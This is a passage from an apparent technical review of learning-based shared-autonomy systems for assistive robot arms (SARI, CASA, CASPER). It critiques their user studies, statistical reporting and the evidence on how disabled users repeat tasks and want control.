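The simplest improvement would be to restore the parts missing from the older baselines. DAgger should go through several rounds of use, correction and retraining, and the dropout and ensemble robots should compare their proposed actions with the user's command, as the original methods do. The comparison should also include two newer methods, a diffusion policy with its own measure of uncertainty and a detector that learns from disagreements with the user. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024) describes another candidate, which keeps improving its assistance within an existing set of skills. The comparison should also cover systems with pretrained models, such as the one in *SAPS* (2026), which blends a person's commands with a large imitation policy.

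Evaluations should then test each method on known tasks, on unlisted tasks after one, three and six recordings, and on unseen tasks near to and far from the recorded ones. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* comes closer to this than the SARI simulations. Its 12 participants did some tasks for which the robot already had relevant skills and others that it had to learn over three repetitions.

The detectors' thresholds also need to be set by the same standard. A researcher could adjust every detector until it wrongly returns control to the user in, say, 10% of attempts at known tasks, and then measure how often each one keeps control on unseen tasks. This would show whether a detector is better at telling known tasks from unseen ones or just has a threshold that makes the robot help more often.

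How SARI compares with newer policies could depend on the amount of data. Lee and colleagues describe expressive policies such as diffusion models as "data-hungry", while SARI began to help after three to six repetitions. A newer policy might easily outperform SARI with hundreds of demonstrations but do worse with only five. For someone who wants help with the fridge this week, how many times they must first open it unaided matters more than how well the robot would do after a year.

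## Controlled studies with human operators

People react to a robot's help in ways that simulated users do not. They wait to see what the arm will do, resist when it moves the wrong way, and sometimes let go of the joystick once it seems to be heading for the right goal. The developers of CASA and SARI ran three controlled studies with human operators, published between 2021 and 2024, with 10 or 11 participants each.

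### CASA on a simulated arm

Zurek and colleagues tested CASA during the pandemic, so their participants used a keyboard to control a simulated JACO arm. Of the 11 participants, ten were men and most had a technical background. They did the three tasks from the expert case study: reaching a listed goal, reaching an unlisted goal, and pouring at an unlisted location. Each participant used direct teleoperation, distance-based policy blending, and CASA, in an order that varied between participants.

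Before each task, participants watched an example path. The researchers measured error as the sum of squared differences between this path and the participant's own. They measured effort by counting key presses and smoothness by summing the arm's squared velocities.

With the listed goal, CASA took less effort (p < .0001) and led to less error (p = .0013) than direct teleoperation. Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good.

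CASA only had to match policy blending on this task. An ordinary test may miss a difference because it has too few participants, so Zurek and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method could be worse by more than a chosen margin. CASA passed with a margin of 0.065 for effort relative to direct teleoperation. Researchers normally fix the margin in advance, but the margins for error alone range from 0.26 to 4.5 across the comparisons, which suggests the team reported the smallest ones that passed. These margins still limit how much worse CASA could be, but it is hard to tell what a difference in error of 4.5 means for someone pouring a drink.

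On the two unlisted tasks, CASA was meant to avoid interfering. With CASA, participants needed less effort (p = .0005) and made less error (p = .005) than with policy blending, and their results were close to those for direct teleoperation. The choice of method had no overall effect on smoothness, probably because policy blending guided participants smoothly to the wrong place when they wanted to pour. For the unlisted goal alone, CASA was smoother (p = .0032).

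The participants then demonstrated each unlisted task five times, and the robot learned cost functions from the demonstrations. When people reached for the formerly unlisted goal again, CASA took less effort than direct teleoperation but did not reduce error or make the motion smoother. The benefit was larger for pouring, which is harder to do by hand.

On the unlisted tasks, only CASA after teaching got good ratings. Before teaching, participants rated it as poorly as the other methods, even though it had not interfered. Participants judged whether the robot understood the task, made it easier and gave useful help, and a robot that correctly stops helping does none of these.

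The study did not test whether CASA's threshold ε would trigger a request for demonstrations at the right time, because the researchers scheduled the teaching. Participants had also practised each unlisted task at least five more times before they used the retrained robot, so practice could account for part of the improvement if the unaided attempts all came earlier. Because everyone had watched the same example path, their demonstrations were probably more alike than a person's everyday attempts would be.

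### SARI over nine attempts

Jonnavittula and Losey reported SARI's first study with people in 2021, and Jonnavittula and colleagues published the detailed statistics in the longer paper. Ten members of the Virginia Tech community, with an average age of 22, used a joystick to steer a real Franka Emika arm. The study's three parts always came in the same order.

Participants began by reaching for a notepad and a tape measure. The policy-blending robot had been given the positions of both objects in advance, and SARI had been given recordings the researchers had made by steering the arm to each one. Both methods reduced human effort compared with direct teleoperation, and the difference between them was not significant for the notepad (p = .370) or the tape measure (p = .203).

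Jonnavittula and colleagues conclude that people could reach known goals just as easily with SARI. The results are consistent with that, but the researchers did not run a non-inferiority test, and a study this small could miss a sizeable difference. With 30 independent pairs of results, a simple paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations. With ten pairs, one per participant, the difference would have to be about one standard deviation.

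In the next part, participants reached for a cup and opened a drawer, nine times each. SARI started without recordings of either task and retrained after every three attempts. The researchers left out policy blending because neither task was on its list, and used the drawer deadlock to show what would happen. After six repetitions, opening the drawer took significantly less effort with SARI (t(29) = 10.5, p < .001). The average difference was very large, at about 1.9 standard deviations. By the end, one participant had stopped helping, yet the robot "continued to move in the correct direction."

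Practice is unlikely to explain a drop this large, because under direct teleoperation the arm moves only while the person steers, and effort stays close to 1 however skilled the person becomes. This also makes direct teleoperation a weak baseline on this measure. The robot took over part of the work after six attempts, but the result does not show that people opened the drawer faster or that another learning method would have needed more attempts.

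Finally, participants returned to the notepad and tape measure so the researchers could test whether the robot had forgotten these goals. For these and the cup, the researchers compared a version of SARI trained on the participant's recordings of all the tasks with one trained only on recordings of the task being tested. Both versions outperformed direct teleoperation, and they did not differ significantly from each other (p = .792 for the notepad, .876 for the tape measure and .416 for the cup).

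This comparison did not include the drawer. In the simulations, SARI's error stayed about the same as it learned up to 20 goals, but its performance declined as it learned more skills. There was therefore little reason from the simulations to expect forgetting in this comparison, and the study with people found no measurable forgetting. The version with all the recordings could also keep training on the old tasks, so it did not have to retain them without data.

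### SARI against CASA

Jonnavittula and colleagues then compared SARI with CASA and direct teleoperation. Ten people used a two-joystick gamepad, with a button to switch between moving and rotating the robot's hand. The tasks were dropping an object, pouring and stirring. The robot share β could not exceed 0.6.

Operating time is the fraction of the task during which the person gives input, and opposing time is the fraction during which the robot's action points against the person's. If someone steers for 8 seconds of a 20-second pour and the robot works against them for 2 seconds, the operating time is 0.4 and the opposing time is 0.1. Because operating time can be low even when the task takes longer, the researchers also looked at the total time on unseen tasks.

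Both learning methods reduced operating time on tasks the robot knew. This agrees with Zurek and colleagues' finding that CASA helps with tasks on its list.

When people performed a pouring or stirring task that the robot had not learned, SARI lowered its confidence and returned control, while CASA's confidence stayed near its maximum, as if the person were doing a task it had learned. The difference in average confidence was significant for both tasks (p < .001). Jonnavittula and colleagues attribute CASA's poor performance to its high confidence.

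With a cap of 0.6, this mistake has a large effect on the user because the robot outweighs a person who commands the same speed in the opposite direction. With a cap of 0.4, the person would outweigh the robot and could finish the task slowly, so the same error in CASA's confidence would have looked like a nuisance instead of a failure.

Participants rated SARI highest for recognising their task and for giving useful help. Direct teleoperation scored best on returning control because it never takes control, but SARI scored significantly better than CASA on this measure. At the end, nine of the ten participants chose SARI as their favourite. If they had each picked one of the three methods at random, the chance of at least nine choosing SARI would be about 0.0004.

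### Why CASA did not return control

In Zurek and colleagues' tests, CASA returned control on unlisted tasks even when the person's path passed close to a listed goal. The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether CASA does what it was designed to do.

CASA's formula gives an idea of the size of the disagreement. It sets the robot's share at 1 − 1/κ, where κ is the fit, so a share of 0.6 requires a κ of at least 2.5. In the original expert tests, the robot had no share for the wrong goals, so κ was at most 1. If the later study used the same formula, its κ was at least 2.5 times as high for tasks that were equally wrong.

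One possible reason is that Jonnavittula and colleagues had to rebuild CASA. They learned the cost functions by adapting existing code for guided cost learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that Zurek and colleagues also cite. They combined this with their own implementation of soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy through trial and error. The original CASA instead used a trajectory optimiser to find the lowest-cost routes.

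This matters because κ depends on how much the cost of the person's path exceeds that of the lowest-cost path. Suppose tk = 60 and λ = 1, and the person's path so far plus the lowest-cost way to finish has a total cost of 80. If the lowest-cost route from the start has a cost of 20, the suboptimality S is 60, κ is 60/122, or about 0.49, and the person keeps all the control. But if a poorly trained policy finds only a route with a cost of 70, S appears to be 10, κ is 60/22, or about 2.7, and the robot reaches its cap of 0.6. The same policy would probably also overestimate the cost of finishing from the current position, which would raise S and cancel part of the error. So a weak planner could cause the failure but would not always do so.

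The learned cost functions are a second possible cause, and they could have caused trouble even in a perfect copy of CASA. Zurek and colleagues showed that CASA returns control when the tasks on its list are goals, for which the cost can be a simple distance. After their robot had learned new cost functions, participants repeated the tasks they had taught it but did not try another task that matched neither the original goals nor the learned functions. Jonnavittula and colleagues did test such a task, with a robot that had learned its known tasks from demonstrations.

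A neural network can give almost the same cost to every motion that differs from its training data. No path then has a much higher cost than the best one, so S is close to 0 whatever the person does. With tk = 60 and λ = 1, κ would be about 30. The network's output could also be scaled too small. If λ + S were 12 instead of 60, κ would rise from 0.5 to 2.5, just enough to reach the cap.

The tasks' similar starts may also have mattered. Someone about to stir might first move the arm much as they would to pour. The fit for pouring would then be justifiably high at first, and it would fall slowly afterwards because CASA's formula covers the whole path. However, this would explain a delay in returning control better than it would explain average confidence near the maximum. SARI's average confidence was also far lower, although the tasks began the same way.

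The last possibility is that the results depend on who ran the tests. Each team found that its own method worked best, on tasks and settings it had chosen itself. This could happen without dishonesty, because developers fix strange behaviour when they notice it in their own system but may accept it as a genuine finding in a rival system. Zurek and colleagues' study has the same weakness, since they chose the policy-blending baseline and the unlisted tasks.

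The learned cost functions seem the most likely cause, though the rebuilt planner may have made the problem worse. Running the rebuilt CASA on the original unlisted-goal task would help separate the two. If it returned control there, the rebuilt planner would probably be sound and the learned functions would be the more likely cause. If it did not, the fault would be in the rebuilt version. Jonnavittula and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could try this.

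So far, the comparison is good evidence that CASA can fail to detect unseen tasks, but weak evidence that it usually does. Even if the failure came from a fault in the rebuilt version, it would matter in practice, because anyone who wants to use CASA on a different arm has to choose a planner, train cost functions and set their scale. A competent team appears to have done this and ended up with a robot that would not return control to the operator.

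### Trials counted as separate people

The degrees of freedom in a statistical test show how many results went into it. The values reported in these papers imply that the researchers often treated several results from one person as if each came from a different person.

| Comparison | Reported test | Results that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| CASA study, listed goal | F(2,30) | 33, or 3 from each of 11 people |
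| CASA study, unlisted tasks before teaching | F(2,62) | 66, or 6 from each of 11 people |
| SARI study, notepad and tape measure | F(2,58) | 90 per object, or 9 from each of 10 people |
| SARI study, drawer | t(29) | 30 pairs, or 3 from each of 10 people |
| SARI study, return to earlier goals | F(2,38) | 60 per object, or 6 from each of 10 people |
| SARI against CASA, confidence | t(29) | 30 pairs per task, or 3 from each of 10 people |
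| SARI against CASA, recognition ratings | F(2,177) | 180, or 18 from each of 10 people |

Repeated trials by the same person are not independent. Someone who holds the joystick lightly will probably do so in all three attempts at a drawer task, so the second and third attempts add less information than attempts by two new participants would. Treating all three attempts as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

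This does not change the conclusion for the drawer. In the worst case, each person's three differences would be identical, leaving only ten independent differences. The t value would then fall from 10.5 to about 5.8 with 9 degrees of freedom, which still gives p < .001. Nine of the ten people chose SARI, and that result isn't affected either, because each person chose once.

In the CASA study, the test for the listed goal may understate CASA's advantage. The same 11 people used all three methods, but the test treats the 33 results as if a different group of 11 had used each one. A test that matched the three results from each person would have 20 error degrees of freedom instead of 30, but it would usually be more sensitive because it would remove differences between fast and slow operators.

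Jonnavittula and colleagues report t(29) = 40.928 for the difference in confidence between SARI and CASA both when people poured and when they stirred. Two sets of 30 measurements are very unlikely to produce t values that agree to three decimal places, so one value was probably copied from the other. The value is also extreme, since it means the average difference was about 7.5 times its standard deviation. This could happen if CASA stayed at its cap in nearly every run while SARI stayed near a much lower level. The direction of the result is probably correct, but the true t value for at least one of the tasks is unknown.

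Zurek and colleagues report F(1,641) for smoothness after teaching, but they had far too little data for 641 degrees of freedom. The 6 is almost certainly a misprint, because their p value of .0054 matches 41 degrees of freedom, the same number they report for effort.

### Expert recordings and short sessions

In the comparison with CASA, Jonnavittula and colleagues trained both methods on expert demonstrations, not on the participants' own attempts. CASA took over eight hours to train, so it could not have learned from a participant's first attempts in time for the next ones. The study therefore tested how well the robots recognised and assisted people they had never recorded, not how quickly each method learns from one user's repetitions.

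Training SARI on an expert's recordings could have helped, because they contain fewer hesitations and overshoots for the policy to copy. It could also have hurt, because a novice's commands differ from an expert's, so the discriminator could misclassify a novice's clumsy pour as an unseen task. SARI still reduced operating time, which suggests that it tolerated some differences between people. The study cannot show whether SARI would adapt to one user's preferred way of pouring, because the training data included no recordings of that user.

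In these three studies, only the cup and drawer tests give direct evidence that SARI learns from a person's own repeated use. They involved ten non-disabled people and two tasks, and included no other learning method for comparison. The single disabled participant in the team's later pilot also used a robot trained on expert demonstrations.

*Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy*, presented at a robotics conference in October 2025, reports that 20 participants finished tasks faster and had a better experience with a system that kept learning from their interactions than with versions that did not. This is some independent evidence that learning during use is worthwhile, but it doesn't settle whether SARI's discriminator or CASA's fit is the better way to detect an unseen task.

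The studies of CASA and SARI also used single sessions, so they could not show how people's behaviour changes over weeks. In a session, participants have just done the same task several times, and the objects are where the researchers put them. At home, someone might open a drawer on Monday and not need it again until Thursday, when the wheelchair is at a different angle and their joystick hand is tired.

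The robot's own success could also change the data it learns from. Jonnavittula and Losey noted in 2021 that a user who trusts the robot may stop giving input altogether, and the participant who no longer assisted by the end of the session had begun to do this. This could affect what SARI learns, because it learns to predict the user's commands, and a person who lets go of the joystick gives a command of zero.

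Suppose the robot has six recordings in which the user pushed towards the drawer at 10 cm/s, and then three in which the user let go and watched. If the policy averages them, it will output about 6.7 cm/s at the same position. If the encoder instead learns to distinguish the hands-off attempts from the others, the policy may output zero for them, and the arm would stop whenever the user relied on it.

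In the longer paper, Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest that the robot could store an interaction only if the user corrected it. This would keep the hands-off attempts out of the dataset, but the robot would need a way to tell a correction from an accidental push. It would also learn mostly from its failures, since a user satisfied with its help has no reason to correct it. Nine attempts at a drawer are too few to show whether a robot trained this way would keep helping after a month.

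## Evidence from disabled users and from daily life

SARI can help at home only if its user repeats a task often enough to teach the robot. Jonnavittula and colleagues base the algorithm on the premise that people "constantly repeat tasks that are important in their everyday life", but they give no measurements to support it.

### How often people repeat everyday tasks

Some figures on daily tasks come from able-bodied adults. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living*, Petrich, Jin and colleagues (2021) examined more than 30 collections of lifelogging data (long-term recordings of what people do) to find out which tasks an assistive arm should support. One collection came from cameras worn by three people for a total of 79 days, and another came from sensors built into doors, taps and other household objects.

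People opened or closed a door, cupboard or drawer 94 times a day. They ate or drank 4.4 times a day according to the sensors and 8.8 times according to the cameras, and they washed their hands 4.7 times. SARI needed six attempts to significantly reduce the effort of opening a drawer. If it needed the same number for other tasks, it would have enough recordings of hand washing after two days, but would need six weeks to collect enough for a task that someone does once a week.

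The figure of 94 covers every door and drawer a person uses. In a home with 20 of them, each would be used fewer than five times a day on average. Petrich and colleagues group them together because a robot would approach them all the same way. This makes sense for a robot that locates the handle with a camera, but SARI learns motions through particular arm positions, so it would have to learn each drawer separately.

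People who use a robot arm probably also repeat tasks less often, because the arm is slow. Petrich and colleagues found that a human reach takes one or two seconds, while published assistive robots take 40 to 90. In kitchen videos, people made about 160 reaches an hour. At 90 seconds each, the same reaches would take a robot four hours. Users therefore choose food and drink that need few movements, such as a snack bar that the robot can hold in front of their face. The tasks they repeat with the arm may differ from those able-bodied people repeat by hand.

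Surveys of disabled people give a better idea of what they want, but they usually measure how important a task is rather than how often it comes up. *A List of Household Objects for Robotic Retrieval* (Choi, Deyle and Kemp, 2009) ranks 43 kinds of object by how important it is for a robot to fetch them. The ranking is based on needs assessments of eight patients with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, and interviews with 15. Someone might rate fetching a dropped phone as very important but drop it only once a month.

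Priorities also change once people have an arm. Petrich and colleagues cite a survey of 67 users who favoured leisure activities and picking up dropped objects before they received one, but shifted towards work-related tasks afterwards. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) notes that an analysis of videos of everyday life ranked tasks quite differently from other methods. A list of tasks that a designer compiles before delivering the arm is therefore likely to miss some of what the user later wants to do. This is a good reason for a robot to learn new tasks, though it doesn't show that users repeat them often.

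The most direct evidence would be a log of every movement people make with their own robotic arms over several months. *Long-term use of the JACO robotic arm* (Beaudoin, Lettre and colleagues, 2019) covers long-term owners, but its data come from questionnaires, interviews and a test of arm function. None of these studies counts how often a disabled person repeats the same task with a robot.

### The same task with a different motion

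Even a task that someone does every day may require a different motion each time. Picking up dropped objects is an extreme case, since they could land anywhere on the floor. A robot that stores arm positions could record a hundred attempts and still have no recording that leads to the next object.

The position of the food varies at home, even though meals seem more regular. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) put a feeding robot in the home of a man with quadriplegia for five days. He had helped to design the system, and he used it to eat ten meals. He spent three of the days in his wheelchair and two in bed. The height and tilt of the bed, the tilt of the chair and the position of the plate all varied. The distance between the plate and the robot's camera varied by around 10 cm from meal to meal.

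The team calculated that a slight misalignment of the camera could move the fork 5 mm off-centre, enough to make some foods roll away. If SARI had learned to reach a plate that was later moved 10 cm, its error could be 20 times as large. The feeding robot avoids this problem by locating the food with a camera before every bite. SARI could also adjust to moved objects if its recordings included their positions relative to the hand, but the designer would have to add a vision system and decide which objects to track.

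Daily tasks also lack clear boundaries. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* describes a drinking-assistance system that takes a cup out of a drawer and pours the drink. If a SARI user marks the whole sequence as one interaction, the robot might not recognise the drawer when the user opens it to get a spoon. Marking each step separately requires the user to give the robot an extra signal several times per drink.

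### The pilot with a disabled participant

Jonnavittula and colleagues tested SARI with one disabled person, who regularly operates wheelchair-mounted robot arms. The participant controlled the robot remotely, watching it on live video from two cameras. They steered it by pressing buttons on a web page, using their wheelchair's joystick to move the cursor.

The session lasted an hour, including 15 minutes to get used to the controls and adjust the cameras. The participant dropped an object into a pan and poured from a can, using direct teleoperation, CASA and SARI. The team collected six demonstrations, which matches one attempt at each task with each method.

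Both CASA and SARI reduced operating time. SARI stayed more confident than CASA and opposed the participant less. These results agree with those from the ten non-disabled participants in the earlier comparison and show that SARI can work with an interface that disabled people already use.

With one attempt per condition, though, the team could not separate the effect of each method from the effects of practice or an unlucky grasp. Operating time may also be a poor measure of work on this interface, because moving the cursor from one button to another takes effort but probably doesn't send the robot a command.

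Jonnavittula and colleagues conclude that SARI can help its target population "without requiring pre-defined tasks", but they chose both tasks in this pilot and trained the robot on them beforehand with expert demonstrations. The pilot therefore did not test whether SARI can learn from a disabled person's own repetitions, or whether it returns control when that person tries a task the robot was not trained on. They could have tested learning in a longer session, since SARI takes less than ten minutes to retrain.

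Small evaluations are common in this field. Of the 195 papers on shared control that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the median among the rest was ten. Disabled participants are harder to recruit, so a pilot with one person is a reasonable start, but its result should carry little weight until others repeat it.

### How much control disabled users want

Jonnavittula and colleagues write that disabled adults who operate assistive robots prefer shared autonomy to both full autonomy and direct teleoperation. The results of one of the two studies they cite for this, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020) by Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, are less clear.

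In a laboratory, a robot arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In the least autonomous version, the participant chose the food, how the robot should skewer it, how it should bring the fork to their mouth, and when. Three other versions each automated one of the last three decisions. The researchers also deliberately introduced robot errors in some trials and showed videos of the different versions to eight more disabled people online.

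The study found no statistically significant differences in preference between the levels of autonomy, but it had too few participants to show that people had no preference. It also could not show that people prefer shared autonomy to direct teleoperation, because the robot planned and carried out every movement itself even in the least autonomous version.

Participants differed in how much they wanted the robot to decide by itself. One wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another was happy with autonomy until something went wrong, and then wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed. On average, participants said they would tolerate failures to pick up food about 30% of the time and failures to deliver it to the mouth about 25% of the time. People with more severe impairments rated the robot significantly higher, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues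 relate to the higher expectations of people who can move more.

One participant, who had access to a robot arm without any autonomous features, estimated that he would need 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth by direct teleoperation. The trials in the study took 1.5 minutes on average. At his estimated pace, six unaided attempts to teach SARI this task would take four and a half hours. Having the robot return control is also much less useful to him than to a student with a gamepad, because it may leave him with a task he can't realistically finish.

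Other evidence favours manual control. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes a small study in which patients used an assistive arm in a manual and an automatic mode. The two modes took about the same time, and the patients wanted to use the manual mode even though it required more effort. Their satisfaction hardly depended on performance in manual mode, but it was highly sensitive to the robot's errors in automatic mode. One explanation in the paper is that manual control lets people regain a sense of autonomy and competence that their disability has limited.

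Petrich and colleagues likewise report that users generally prefer to stay in continuous control. In their example, someone changes their mind while the robot is delivering food and opens their mouth to speak, but the robot puts the food in. Karim et al. (2023) note that several feeding studies found users did not always prefer full autonomy.

These findings affect where designers should set the threshold at which SARI or CASA returns control to the user. If people resent a robot's mistakes more than their own, the robot should return control readily. But someone who needs 45 minutes for one bite may prefer a robot that often guesses wrongly to one that often stops helping. A single threshold cannot suit both kinds of user, so users should be able to adjust it, along with the cap on the robot's share of control.

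### Taking back control at home

Few home studies have tested such choices over several days. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) says that relatively few robots that handle objects have been used repeatedly in homes. Its system uses a wearable device to read electrical signals from the user's muscles, and the evaluation included personalised tasks and standard daily activities.

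Researchers usually decide which tasks people repeat in these studies. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), a man with quadriplegia used a mobile robot for a week. Every day he did the same difficult task, which involved a blanket, a tissue and the trash, so that the researchers could track his progress. They chose most of the other tasks from ones he had done in earlier robot studies, and some required custom tools or changes to his home. His daily repetition is therefore weak evidence of what he would have repeated by choice.

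The feeding study by Nanavati and colleagues gives more detail about what goes wrong. Light reflected from the user's forehead confused the face detector, so a caregiver put a cap on his head. A screw hole in the camera's case had broken in transit, and the fork no longer came down in the right place. In some positions, the planning software rejected every route to the food. The robot picked up about 80% or more of the bites by itself in only five of the ten meals.

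The user could still eat all ten meals because he could pause the robot at any time and steer it himself. Sometimes he let the robot move the fork above the food, then steered it the rest of the way. At other times he steered the robot to a better starting position and let it continue. He said that if a robot kept failing without this option, he would tell it, "Just give me regular control."

The system also let him change the position in which the arm waited before approaching his face. He adjusted it so that rotating a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth. One button press then replaced a tiring series of commands, which the researchers had not anticipated. But he did not want to customise everything, and when they showed him how the robot modelled nearby obstacles, he told them to automate it completely.

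SARI hands back control when its discriminator detects unfamiliar behaviour, whereas this user decided for himself. The two methods could be combined by adding a button that sets the robot share β to 0. The user could then overrule the discriminator when it is wrong but has high confidence, without pushing against the arm. The software could also use the presses to train the discriminator, since each would mark a moment when the robot's help was unwelcome. The user would need to reach the button quickly, which may be difficult for someone who controls a computer by mouth or voice.

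The user also couldn't work while eating, because he had to watch the robot, though he managed to eat while watching television. He said that if setting up and adjusting the robot took his caregivers too long, it would be reasonable for them to feed him instead. The researchers were present throughout to set up the robot, cut the food and monitor the software, so the study doesn't show how he would have managed without them. A robot that learns from repeated use could save some of this work if it stored his adjustments, but would add to it if someone had to start and stop every recording or delete bad ones.

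### When the person stops steering

As a robot gets better at helping, its user changes how they steer. Jonnavittula and colleagues call this co-adaptation and acknowledge that SARI doesn't account for it. One participant in their study let go of the joystick within nine attempts, so over months of use co-adaptation could affect most recordings.

Letting go can slow the arm even before the robot retrains. Suppose SARI has six recordings of a person pushing towards a drawer at 10 cm/s, and β is 0.8. If the person lets go, the arm at first continues at 8 cm/s. The discriminator then receives a command of zero at a position where every recording contains a push. If it classifies this as unfamiliar and β falls to 0.2, the arm slows to 2 cm/s, and the person has to push again to get help. This did not happen when the participant let go, and the robot kept moving in the right direction.

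In the longer term, recordings without steering are a problem because they contain no commands worth imitating. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest storing only the interactions that the person corrected, which would keep such recordings out and make the dataset smaller. At 20 uses a day, a year of use produces 7,300 recordings. If the person corrected the robot in one use out of ten, it would store only 730 of them and could retrain faster.

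The rule needs an exception for new tasks. When the robot doesn't recognise a task, β is close to 0 and the person does all the steering, so there is nothing to correct. Under the rule, the software would discard these recordings, which it needs for learning new tasks. It should therefore also keep any interaction in which the person steered most of the way.

Storing whole interactions also means storing many steps in which the person gave no command. Suppose opening the drawer takes 20 seconds, the software records ten steps per second, and the person corrects the robot for two seconds. The recording then has 20 steps with a useful command and 180 with a command of zero. Training on all 200 would teach the policy to stop for most of the motion. Keeping only the 20 corrected steps as training targets would avoid this, and the older recordings would still cover the rest of the task.

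Another option is to treat inaction as approval. For the 180 steps in which the person did nothing, the software could store the arm's motion as if the person had commanded it. The robot would then learn from its successes too, but it would also learn from mistakes that the person merely put up with. Participants in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues were willing to tolerate quite frequent errors, and someone who finds every button press tiring has a strong reason not to correct a small error. After several rounds of retraining, a slightly bad route to the drawer could become the robot's standard route.

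People adapt in ways that no filter on recordings would detect. When the man in the feeding study changed the arm's waiting position, he could replace a long series of commands with a single rotation. A robot that had learned the old series would not have recognized the new command and might have returned control to him just as he had found an easier way to eat. It would have needed several more meals to learn his new method.

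### Separate models for separate contexts

Jonnavittula and colleagues propose handling many skills with separate models for contexts such as cooking and dining. In the feeding study, however, some of the contexts that mattered most were physical, such as whether the user ate dinner in bed or in a wheelchair. The two require different arm positions, so a single dining model would have to learn both.

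Dividing the data more finely would slow down learning. Suppose someone uses the arm to drink 12 times a week, three times for each combination of place (bed or wheelchair) and cup position (left or right). Four separate models would get three recordings each in the first week, while one shared model would get 12. SARI needed three to six recordings to start helping, so some of the separate models might not be useful until the second week.

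The robot would also have to select the right model before the person had steered very far. If it chose the cooking model at the dinner table, it could mistake familiar dining tasks for new ones. If the person was doing something that belonged to neither context, choosing the closer model would repeat the mistake of a robot with a fixed list of goals. The software would need to be able to reject every model, as CASA can reject every task on its list.

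A single model that receives the context as an extra input might work better. It could learn from all 12 recordings of drinking while accounting for the tilt of the chair and the position of the cup. The robot would need sensors to measure both, and this would not by itself solve the problem of learning many skills. But it would use the person's repetitions more efficiently, which matters most to people who find each one exhausting.

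## Systems that use pretrained models to guess new goals

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use models already trained on other data to reduce the need for repetition. A language model can link a fridge with opening and a jar of pasta with pouring before the user has done either with the robot, and a vision-language model can make the same links from a camera image. The robot can then propose goals that no designer listed and no user has demonstrated. It still has to work out which goal the user has in mind and how to move the arm to achieve it.

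### Inferring an object and a skill from steering

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a wheeled robot with two arms. While the user steers, the software detects the objects in the camera image, and the vision-language model GPT-4o lists plausible combinations of an object and a skill, such as picking up a jar or pressing a door button. The instructions to the model rule out combinations that can't work yet, such as grasping something more than 0.7 metres away.

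GPT-4o then receives images from the most recent steering and chooses the combination that best explains it. To make the motion easier to follow, the software labels the objects, highlights the gripper and draws an arrow showing its recent path. In one offline test, the user was holding a jar of pasta, and the gripper had moved closer to a box of sweetener than to a pan. Methods based on distance predicted that the user wanted to pour the pasta into the sweetener box, while CASPER chose the pan.

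The software measures confidence by sending the same question to the model several times in parallel and counting matching answers. Suppose it sends the question five times and requires four matching answers. If three answers are "pour into the pan" and two are "pour into the bowl", the robot stays silent and the user keeps steering. If four answers are "pour into the pan", the robot suggests this aloud, and the user presses one key to accept or another to reject. If the user accepts, the robot completes the step alone and hands control back. The robot share β is therefore 0 while the user steers and 1 while the robot works.

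The model's answers can all match and still be wrong. Its instructions limit it to a list of candidate goals, so if the true goal is missing, all five answers may name the same wrong one, much as Bayesian goal inference can assign high probability to a wrong goal. CASPER's key press makes this error much less serious, since the user can reject a suggestion before the arm moves. The agreement check still helps avoid interruptions. When Liu and colleagues removed it, a larger share of the predictions was wrong, regardless of how much of the user's steering the model had as input.

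### Testing CASPER with 13 people

The 13 participants were all able-bodied. In one task, they used the robot to take a pasta jar from a shelf, carry it to a table and pour the pasta into a container. Another task had five steps and involved carrying a toy through a door that needed a key card. In the last task, they opened three kinds of door. The researchers compared CASPER with direct teleoperation and two older ways of inferring the goal.

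| Method | Tasks completed | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 76.4% | 256.0 |
| Nearest goal | 40.3% | 248.0 |
| Bayesian inference | 45.0% | 253.1 |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 |

The two older methods only supported grasping, so Liu and colleagues helped them by having CASPER choose the skill, which left them to choose only the object. However, the Bayesian version in the user study used only the distance from the gripper to each object, not the joystick commands. The team chose it because a version that used the commands had done about equally well in offline tests. In the comparison with direct teleoperation, which is easier to interpret, CASPER raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points and cut the average time by about 15%.

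Participants also reported less workload with CASPER than with direct teleoperation on every measure except how well they thought they had performed. Some of the remaining problems came from how the robot carried out a step. One participant said that the robot sometimes guessed correctly what they wanted but failed partway through, leaving the arm in a position that made it harder to control.

CASPER can recognise objects that no designer anticipated, but it has a fixed list of eight skills: picking up, placing, pouring, pressing a button, tapping a card, pushing a door open and two kinds of driving. It could drive to a fridge but not pull the door open, so the user would have to do that by direct teleoperation every time until a developer added a pulling skill. Liu and colleagues say adding one is straightforward, but they leave learning skills from users to future work. A better vision-language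 model than GPT-4o might guess goals more accurately, but it would not add the missing skill.

### A list of goals that changes with the scene

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* describes a system from September 2026 that generates its list of goals and also learns new skills from the user. The paper calls the system a particle filter, a standard method for estimating something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses, called particles. Each particle in this system is a possible goal. Dylan Losey, who co-developed SARI, also worked on this system.

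The software turns the camera image into a text description of the objects and their positions. A language model reads this description, along with the goals that the user has already completed or rejected, and proposes goals in the form of an action and an object, such as Open(Fridge). Several copies of the request run in parallel, and the software groups proposals that mean the same thing. It goes through the proposals one by one until the estimated coverage reaches 0.95:

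coverage = 1 − f₁/n

Here n is the number of proposals so far and f₁ is the number of goals proposed exactly once. If 20 proposals include only one such goal, the coverage is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 and the software stops. It then drops goals proposed only once and gives each remaining goal a starting weight proportional to how often the model proposed it.

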